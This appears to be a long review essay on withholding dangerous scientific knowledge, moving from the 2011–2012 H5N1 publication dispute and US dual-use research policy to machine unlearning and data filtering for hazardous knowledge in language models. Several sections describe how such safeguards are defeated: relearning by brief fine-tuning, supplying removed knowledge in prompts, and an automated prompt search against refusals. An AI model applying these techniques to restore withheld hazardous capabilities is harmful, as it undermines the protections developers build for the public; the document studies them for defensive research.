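Scientists welcomed the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in Physics Today, called it a milestone in a debate dating from a 1976 Pentagon advisory report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was warier and identified a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive leaves in place any statutory restrictions, including export controls and the rules on Restricted Data.

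### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by 2011 had died. It didn't spread easily between people, and scientists were unsure whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that it could, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each produced altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people.

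The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011, according to a press statement from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2012). The US government asked this board of outside expert advisers to review both papers. Its members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. They defended this advice in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013), saying they had found the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and acknowledging that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before.

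The government passed on the advice as a request because it had little power under NSDD-189 to restrict unclassified research, and one of the laboratories was in another country. The researchers and journals mostly cooperated. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota that also runs a news service, reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that the researchers received the advice on 1 December, and that one of Fouchier's colleagues said the group had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. Both journals held the papers back. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of work that was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

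The plan to redact the papers depended on sharing the missing details with those who had a legitimate need for them, such as laboratories that track H5N1 in birds and people. The government promised in December to set up secure access, but at the end of March it still had no way of doing so. The board called the need for a system "pressing" and blamed the delay on complex questions, many of them legal. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified and how to stop them from passing the papers on.

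Withholding the results from countries where the virus was circulating would also have been diplomatically awkward. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive benefits in return. Both teams had obtained their virus samples through the WHO's network, and the WHO warned that December that the research must not undermine the agreement.

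### The reversed vote

At a WHO meeting in February 2012, the authors presented further data and clarified their findings, then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members talked to the authors, flu experts, journal editors and security specialists, and their agenda included a classified briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the standard they applied, which favours open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety, or the risk is so great that no benefit could justify it.

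The board now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, with some clarifications to the text. The majority judged that neither revised paper would help anyone misuse the research soon, and thought the details might improve surveillance and the choice of vaccines. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information.

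The six dissenters concluded that the same Fouchier manuscript would enable misuse immediately. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board changed its position because it had come to understand the public health value of the work. That is plausible for his paper, but the members who dissented on Fouchier's paper had heard the same case and were not persuaded.

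The Dutch government then also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad, relying on the same kind of law that Meyer had invoked in 1977. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about seven and eight months after the October submissions. Ordinary peer review would have taken some of that time. The security review delayed the details by months and contributed to the year-long pause in research, but it kept very little secret.

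### From reviewing papers to refusing grants

The board's members concluded from the affair that officials should look for dual-use problems early in a project, long before there is a manuscript. "Dual-use" research can serve both good and harmful purposes. On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the government released a policy for reviewing federally funded dual-use research. It added rules for universities and other institutions in 2014 and for work on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017.

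A 2024 policy merged these rules. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes its two categories, one for dual-use research of concern and one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy also barred federal money for either kind of work in seven countries, including China and Russia.

Universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. Gain-of-function research alters an organism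 to give it new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The NIH (2025) stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave grant holders until 30 June to report any such research it had missed.

The White House released the replacement on 28 July 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*), nearly eleven months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the earlier lists of regulated pathogens and instead covers experiments according to what they might lead to. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research is intended to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and the result could seriously harm society. Two of the outcomes are making an agent more transmissible and changing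 which species it infects, so experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would almost certainly not qualify for funding now.

A single independent body reviews research that might produce one of the seven outcomes but whose proposers believe it will not. Its members have 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in urgent cases. The test is whether scientists who know the subject would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Researchers must assess their own work in writing, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which researchers reported no such risk. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

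Review of finished papers remains mostly voluntary. The policy encourages journals to consider stricter review for risky manuscripts. Funding agencies can, however, require grant recipients to take steps to reduce information risks, and institutions are to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Both provisions are hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, under which the government was supposed to either classify research or leave it unrestricted.

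The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government has listed as a concern. An interagency group will instead monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Proposals to restrict the pathogen data used to train AI models are separate from this policy.

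In late 2026 the policy was in force but largely unimplemented. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. No agency appears to have issued any by early December. Research that the NIH flagged in 2025 stays paused until the agency's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page sets out specific requirements. The pause affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Critics quoted there find the inclusion of tuberculosis odd because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

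Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, was also uneasy, and told the same article's reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories of banned research would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy's drafters anticipated this objection, so they exempted the development of essential medical products and let officials weigh the benefits of research that contributes to them. However, a researcher planning an experiment may find it hard to predict how officials will weigh those benefits.

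### Is review worth its cost?

Supporters of review argue that nobody can undo publication, while a journal can still print a paper it has held back. Judge Warren relied on this difference in the *Progressive* case. The members of the biosecurity board made a similar argument in 2012 and added that scientists have a duty "to do no harm".

But a delay can also do irreversible harm. If H5N1 had begun to spread between people early in 2012, laboratories waiting for the missing details might have been slower to recognise it, and publishing the papers in June would not have helped those already infected. A delay also achieves little if others will soon find the same thing. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, and the board acknowledged that they had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably try similar experiments. Delay is most useful when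 a discovery is hard to repeat and defenders can use the extra time, and neither was clearly true of H5N1.

Opponents of review argue that reviewers can't predict how people will use research. Davida made this argument about cryptography, and the biosecurity board's record gives it some support. The board moved from unanimous opposition to majority approval in about four months. Its defenders can fairly reply that the papers had changed and that the members had new evidence, which is how review should work. The 12 to 6 split is stronger evidence for the opponents, because experts given the same briefings disagreed about whether the same manuscript was immediately dangerous.

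Still, reviewers can help without predicting every use. The NSA cleared 44 of about 46 papers without objection, so quick review can let most harmless work through. It is much less reliable for the few papers that matter most. Moving the decision to the funding stage doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because reviewers must then judge results that don't exist yet. But if the research is never carried out, it can't leak from the laboratories that would have done it.

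The other main objection is that secrecy shuts out defenders. The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued in 2011 that the H5N1 work should be published in full because the best experiments often come from "scientific unknowns" who bring a fresh view to a problem (Zimmer, 2011, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*). Officials can't put such people on a list of approved readers, because nobody knows in advance who they are. The board's dissenters partly answered this objection by arguing that public health agencies weren't equipped to use the details quickly. They may have been right about surveillance in 2012, but their argument is a weaker answer to Racaniello, who was concerned with understanding the virus over the longer run.

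The H5N1 case suggests that controlled access, the obvious compromise, is hard to arrange. Although the authors were willing and there were only two papers to share, the government endorsed the idea and still couldn't put it into practice in almost four months. A company that set up the trusted-user database O'Brien and colleagues suggest would have an easier job than the governments of 2012, because it would run the database itself and could close misused accounts. It would still have to decide whom to trust, and a list of established virologists would leave out the unknown researchers Racaniello had in mind.

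## What it would mean for knowledge to be absent from a model

It is harder to say what it means for a language model to lack a piece of knowledge than for a reader to lack a specific paper that officials have withheld, because the model does not store its training documents as separate items. The usual definition comes from research on privacy.

### The retrained model as the standard

The UK Biobank holds medical and genetic records from half a million volunteers, who may withdraw at any time. Researchers have trained thousands of models on those records. Ginart, Guan and colleagues, one of whom had received a notice that some volunteers had withdrawn, considered how to remove a person's data from a trained model. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) proposed that the updated model should be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without that data.

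Training is partly random, so two runs on the same text produce different models. The definition therefore compares which models each procedure could produce and how likely each one is. If *T* is the training data, *F* is the forget set, and *R* is the rest of *T*, then unlearning is exact when *Unlearn*(*Train*(*T*), *F*) has the same probability distribution as *Train*(*R*) for every *T* and *F*.

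Exact unlearning is rarely achievable for large models, so most researchers settle for an approximation. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a common version that uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the chance that unlearning produces a model in that set must be at most *e* to the power ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ. The same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than the other.

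Filtering automatically meets the exact standard for whatever text it removes, which is why the filtered model is the benchmark for unlearning. With either method, a developer can choose the wrong text to remove, but unlearning can also fail to produce a model that matches the filtered one.

Under this standard, the lowest test score isn't necessarily the best. A model that never saw the forget set may still answer some of the questions correctly from general knowledge, and it behaves differently from a model that refuses every question. Yoon and colleagues also point out that if the model learned a general skill from the forget set, the unlearned model must lose that skill, unless it would have learned the skill from the remaining data anyway.

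They argue that most work on hazardous knowledge isn't unlearning in this sense. The WMDP benchmark doesn't specify which training documents to delete, and someone has to decide where weapon-making ends and ordinary chemistry begins. They would call such work suppression. The distinction is fair, but a developer worried about weapons cares much more about what the model can do than about which document it learned from. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that suits this concern better. Its forget set is a sample of the unwanted capability, and its ideal is an "oracle", a model whose training text contained nothing directly related to that capability.

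### Why matching outputs is not enough

Ren and colleagues' formula measures the distance between two models' outputs. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when that distance is almost zero. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on only the English. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

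When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the copy relearned it much faster than the oracle. The same happened in a second experiment, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division. When they trained a model with fresh random weights to copy the oracle, it relearned about as slowly as the oracle did, so the difference must have come from what was left in the old weights. The models were small and the subjects artificial, but the result shows that a model can behave as if it lacks knowledge while keeping most of what it needs to recover it.

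Unlearning also has theoretical limits on how closely it can match retraining. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use only the forget set, the data to be removed. One such method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the model worse on that data. When two linear models have been trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, gradient ascent moves their predictions apart exponentially with the number of steps. After enough steps, at least one of them must therefore differ from a model retrained without the forget set.

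Yu and colleagues saw the same dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each model on four datasets in different orders, then had every copy unlearn the dataset of refusals. In one model with about a billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 0.18 if last.

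*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) traces part of the problem to information that training discards. Suppose a program learns a cut-off from many examples and keeps only the example at the boundary. Deleting that example requires the next one along, which the program no longer has. In the worst case, it would have had to keep the whole dataset. Neither result rules out methods that also use a retain set, as RMU does, but both undermine the hope that a developer could unlearn with only the finished model and a list of things to forget.

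Inspecting the weights doesn't settle whether a developer has unlearned the data either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different datasets can produce the same model, so a developer could claim to have unlearned something without changing the weights. They conclude that an auditor can verify only that the developer ran a particular procedure. This is a serious problem for privacy, where the law concerns whose data was used. It matters less for weapons, since a given model is equally dangerous whichever dataset produced it.

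### Removing documents and removing a capability

Even perfect retraining only removes documents. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks for retraining for this reason. A developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses from a dataset, but a model may learn how to synthesize a toxic molecule from a pattern across many documents, most of them harmless.

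The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed images, with no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had taken and shared their own photographs of the character, for example at Disney World. Removing every picture of a mouse would be more thorough, but it would also remove many images that nobody objected to. Similarly, a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few developers would want a model that knew no high-school chemistry.

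This counts against both methods, because a developer who uses unlearning has to draw the same boundary when assembling the forget set. But Bogen and colleagues mainly argue against guarantees. They accept that removing data can make an unwanted output less likely, which may matter a lot to a developer who mainly wants to avoid helping novices. How much protection removal gives depends on how easily a model, or its user, can supply the missing knowledge.

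### Inferring a censored fact from the remaining text

A model might infer the missing knowledge during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact from hints spread across other documents after every statement of it had been deleted. They replaced the names of five cities with labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example related the city to a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away, usually by distance, and no single example gave the answer.

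The models named the right city 56% of the time on average when asked afterwards what the label stood for. They could also answer questions about the city's country and food. They did this with none of the distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, which suggests the fine-tuned models had worked out the answer during training.

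Four other tasks involved biased coins, hidden arithmetic functions, mixtures of two functions and logical variables. Results varied a lot. Models could usually write out a simple function after seeing only pairs of its inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complicated ones and did poorly on mixtures. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

Later work extends the finding. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to real filtering, though it concerns grammar. The researchers took 15 grammatical patterns, deleted the sentences that directly illustrated each one, and identified the 60,000 remaining sentences that most influenced what the model learned about it. They then retrained without those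 sentences. Accuracy fell further than when they removed a matched random group of the same size, for every pattern and all five reference models. The models had evidently been learning the patterns partly from indirect evidence.

Filtering is vulnerable to this argument because its main attraction is that the model never learned the hazardous fact. The best reply is that the experiments made inference easy. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of clean clues to one simple answer, and clues to grammar appear throughout ordinary text. A laboratory method, however, has many steps, and the relevant hints may be few and hard to find. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage inferences complex enough to matter for safety. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but it is less reassuring for the models of late 2026, which reason far better and can do so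 at length before answering.

Unlearning has the same weakness. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) describe a model that has lost the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone can deduce the missing one. Wu and colleagues trained four models on facts about 100 invented people, then used four unlearning methods to remove single facts. The methods easily removed the target fact, but they either left the model with other facts that implied it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

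Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, found the same problem in models with 27 and 31 billion weights, using relationships between characters in the Harry Potter books. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, then unlearns a minimal set of facts that breaks every chain. It removed the target more thoroughly than ordinary unlearning and did less damage than removing all the supporting facts. However, it can only break the chains it finds, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a search may miss some. Family relationships in fiction also follow much tidier logic than facts in virology do.

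Unlearning has one advantage here, because a developer can test the finished model for dangerous knowledge it has inferred and add that knowledge to the forget set. With filtering, the developer has to guess before training what the model will infer.

### Supplying the knowledge at the time of use

A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024) and give the following example. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer then removes the idea of a tiger completely. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define "tiger" in one sentence and then ask about tigers as before.

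Shumailov and colleagues stress that supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt works even against exact unlearning. Their definition also covers knowledge the model never learned, so the problem applies equally to filtering. Experiments support this, since filtered models did well once they were given the relevant text. Some unlearning methods might resist this better than filtering does. A method that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever a hazardous subject comes up could also interfere when the subject appears in a pasted document, whereas filtering leaves no such mechanism in the model.

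A model that lacks hazardous knowledge could still help a user who has a document but can't follow it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user with a recipe for a toxic molecule who asks the model to explain the difficult parts, or who lacks only one harmless-looking detail. The model adds less for a user who would need to paste in a whole protocol, since that user already has the knowledge. Developers also worry about models with search tools, which might find the document for the user.

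Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to screen a model's inputs and outputs, however well they have removed the knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce such screening. Screening can also reveal information, much as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did, because an attacker may infer from a refusal to discuss one recipe that it is the one worth pursuing.

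### Shared foundations

A further objection is that removing the concepts behind hazardous knowledge also removes harmless knowledge that depends on them. In the tiger example, to stop the model from understanding tigers even when a user defines them, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model could then no longer describe a zebra. Similarly, if a weapon and a medicine depend on the same chemistry, removing that chemistry takes away the model's knowledge of the medicine too, while keeping it leaves the model with most of the knowledge the weapon requires.

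The objection applies to both methods. Filtering may discard textbooks that teach useful things. Unlearning alters weights that also carry useful knowledge, which may be why the methods Wu and colleagues tested did so much damage when they removed enough knowledge to block a deduction.

But shared foundations are only a problem if the model or the user can work out the hazardous knowledge from them. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did, but it took them about three person-years. If it takes that much work, a developer can keep the foundations and remove only the specialised material that builds on them.

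Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer some evidence that this can work. They removed medical text from the training data while trying to keep biology. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions in biology and other subjects. The models evidently couldn't infer medicine from the biology they had learned. Filtering was also more effective in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, and a much more capable model might infer more of the missing medicine.

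## Experiments that remove knowledge after training

In most experiments on unlearning hazardous knowledge, researchers first fine-tune a finished model to do badly on a forget set. They then check that its score on the WMDP questions has fallen towards 25% while its scores on other tests have held up. Several methods had passed that check by 2024. Researchers then began fine-tuning the altered models again to see whether the knowledge came back, and it usually did.

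### How the main methods work

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, because *p* can always shrink further, and after too much gradient ascent the model stops writing sensible text about anything.

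Gradient difference adds a counterweight by lowering the loss on the retain set at the same time. It minimises

−*L*(forget) + α × *L*(retain),

where *L* is the average loss on each set and α controls how much the retain set counts. A popular refinement called negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with one that levels off. It compares the probability that the model now gives a forget-set text with the probability the original model gave it, and pushes less hard as the ratio approaches zero. Ren and colleagues report a proof that NPO drifts away from the original model exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

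RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the inside of the model instead of its predictions. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use. RMU picks a random direction *u* and then trains a few layers to minimise

‖*h*(forget) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖².

*h* is the activations of the model being changed, *h*₀ is those of the original model, and *c* is a constant that sets the target size of the activations on hazardous text. The first term pushes the activations on all hazardous text towards the same meaningless values, so later layers receive little information about the text. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

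Zou and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breaking in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as a way to interrupt a model while it is producing harmful output. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a comparison of twelve methods first released in October 2025, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) consider it closely related to RMU. Circuit breaking lowers the cosine similarity between the model's new activations on harmful text and its original ones, whereas RMU moves activations toward a random target. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

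Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression, and gradient ascent and its variants as attempts at real removal because they reverse the training that put the knowledge there. This classification is based on what the methods are meant to do. Experiments are needed to show whether gradient ascent removes any more knowledge than RMU does.

### RMU's first results

When Li and colleagues published RMU with the WMDP benchmark in March 2024, the results looked very good. In a model with about 7 billion weights, RMU lowered the WMDP score from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods, which left more hazardous knowledge in place and did more damage to the model's other knowledge. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge.

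RMU also resisted a prompt-based attack. An automated search quickly overcame an ordinary model's refusals, but it got only gibberish from the RMU model, even after more than 2,500 steps.

Li and colleagues reported that the model kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which they had not meant to remove.

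### Gone, or hidden?

All of these tests looked at what the model would say. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested what was left in the weights. By their definition, unlearning removes a fact only if nobody could tell from the final weights which version of it the model had trained on. For example, if a model has unlearned the year the World Health Organization was founded, nobody should be able to tell from its weights whether its training documents said 1948 or 1949.

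Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information, or how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. This definition is related to the retrained-model standard, but it is easier to test because it concerns a single answer. It only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. For example, any model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out implausible founding dates.

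Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by attacking models after unlearning. In an ordinary relearning test, fine-tuning a model on the forgotten material may simply teach it the material again. To avoid this, they chose facts that are independent of one another and divided them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*. They made the model unlearn both groups, retrained it on *T* alone, and tested it on *V*. For example, learning that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. If a model that has just relearned the first date can then give the second, the second date must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

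Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts: the years of major events in the twentieth century, questions from MMLU grouped into unrelated categories, a version of WMDP, and invented people with random birth years. They kept only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions because many test the same fact or skill. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, with four parts in *T* and one in *V*. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions, to make sure they were dealing with facts and not with one style of question.

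The experiments used gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mostly on an 8-billion-weight model, with each method's strength set so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5%. Gradient difference and RMU cut accuracy on the target facts more than training on wrong answers did. Retraining on *T* then brought back most of *V*. For everything learned in pretraining, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

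Lucky guesses inflate the 88% recovery figure a little. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score 25% by chance, which would count as a 42% recovery. An 88% recovery would mean a score of 52.8%. After correcting both scores for guessing, the attack would still have restored about 79% of the facts the model had known, none of which were in the retraining data.

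Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because the researchers had limited their strength to protect the model's other abilities. They increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until the model's accuracy on other knowledge had dropped to 25%. After retraining, its accuracy on the dates was still high, so the stronger RMU had made the model much less useful without removing the facts.

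The random birthdays were an exception. The model had to learn these by fine-tuning, since the people don't exist. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers did much better here, with recovery below 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but RMU's recovery rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is superficial and easy to reverse. Several well-known unlearning benchmarks insert facts by fine-tuning and then measure how well a method removes them, so a method could do well on such a benchmark and still fail to remove the biology a model learned in pretraining.

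The birthday test also shows that small errors in the data can change the result. In an earlier draft, the list had a few duplicated names with different birthdays, and retraining appeared to recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger fixed the list, and the recovery mostly disappeared for those two methods.

They also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held them. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on those the model was meant to keep was 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83%. So the test can find knowledge that is hidden person by person, at least in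 this artificial setting. It could still miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of a model, and it can't be used on skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

Other teams reached similar results. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of RMU models by fine-tuning them on only ten unrelated examples, which could not have taught the models any virology. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) undid the effects of leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

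### Twelve methods compared

The twelve methods in Fan and colleagues' comparison fall into three families. Five, including gradient difference and NPO, push the model's predictions away from the original's. Four, including RMU and circuit breaking, disrupt its activations. Three train the model to reject hazardous questions, for instance by saying it doesn't know. Fan and colleagues applied all twelve to the same model with 8 billion weights, using a forget set of biosecurity text.

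They mainly criticize earlier work for relying on multiple-choice questions, so they also had the models answer the WMDP questions in their own words. A second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU, 18% after circuit breaking and 38% after one of the rejection methods. The RMU model's multiple-choice score was 27%, close to chance, but a model can't pick the right answer by luck when it has no options, so its replies were probably still drawing on some of the knowledge.

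NPO did far better on this measure, at 2%, but largely because it had damaged the model's ability to write. When asked about a risk in synthesising viruses, the NPO model repeated the same nonsense string. Fan and colleagues examined the model's internal scores for the letters A, B, C and D. They found that NPO had pushed all four down to similar low values while RMU had mostly changed their order, two kinds of failure that look alike on a multiple-choice test.

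They repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on a 14-billion-weight model from another developer:

| Test after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| Hazardous questions, open answers | 28% | 34% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72% | 76% |
| School maths problems, worked out in writing | 0% | 90% |
| Following written instructions | 14% | 45% |
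| Hazardous questions after relearning on the forget set | 69% | 79% |
| Hazardous questions after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks | 53–70% | 32–36% |

The NPO model solved none of the maths problems, although the methods look about equally good from the first and third rows alone.

The last two rows matter most for open-weight models. Fine-tuning on the forget set undid both methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as solving maths problems or judging whether a film review is favourable, undid most of NPO's effect but very little of RMU's. A company that adapts an NPO model for a harmless purpose could therefore restore the hazardous knowledge without meaning to or noticing. RMU's resistance to accidental recovery is an advantage, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately restoring the knowledge.

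People also compress models, storing each weight with fewer digits, so that they run on cheaper hardware. In a test on copyrighted books, compression to 4 bits per weight raised the NPO model's score for remembered content from 2 to 30. On WMDP, compression made almost no difference to either method, so results about forgetting a book evidently don't carry over to forgetting a field of biology.

Some of the twelve methods include a defence against relearning, and most of these held up better than the methods they were built on. One of them, tampering attack resistance (TAR), trains the model against simulated attempts to undo the unlearning. It resisted Fan and colleagues' attacks well, but the model's open-ended answers to ordinary questions got markedly worse. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's developers had found a kind of fine-tuning that defeats it.

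### Useful knowledge that benchmarks miss

The loss of introductory virology in the first RMU model was easy to find because MMLU has a virology section. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses that no existing test covers. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set. The last condition keeps them from counting intended losses as damage.

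The researchers searched in two ways. First, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For example, if a forget-set text explains how to mix two substances into a bomb, a harmless question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For RMU, this produced 1,000 questions, and 105 remained after they removed invalid ones and any that overlapped with the forget set. The overlap was large because RMU's forget set consists of biology papers, which contain a lot of ordinary biology.

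For the second search, Ko and colleagues trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judge model assessed each question and reply, and the question-writing model received the highest reward when the question was valid and the reply was gibberish. It received extra reward for variety, to keep it from repeating one successful question. After filtering and removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 75 questions for RMU.

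The judge scored answers from 1 to 10. On the keyword questions, the original model averaged 7.8 and the RMU model 4.5. The RMU model got the lowest score on 45.7% of its answers, usually because they were incomplete or unintelligible. On the 75 questions from the second search, the average fell from 7.7 to 1.0, and 98.7% of the RMU model's answers got the lowest score.

Ko and colleagues picked the 75 questions behind the 98.7% figure because the model failed them, so the figure shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The 45.7% figure is more informative because the keyword questions were written without looking at the unlearned model's answers. It applies only to questions close to the forget set, but those are the questions a vaccine researcher or a biology student would ask. For example, the RMU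 model couldn't coherently answer how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

Standard benchmarks showed almost none of this. The same RMU model fell from 58.5% to 57.4% on MMLU and lost nothing on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its average on a test of written conversation fell from 7.3 to 7.0 out of 10. These tests use fixed questions on many subjects, most of them unrelated to virology. Multiple-choice tests also can't detect when a model still recognises the right answer but can no longer write a paragraph about it.

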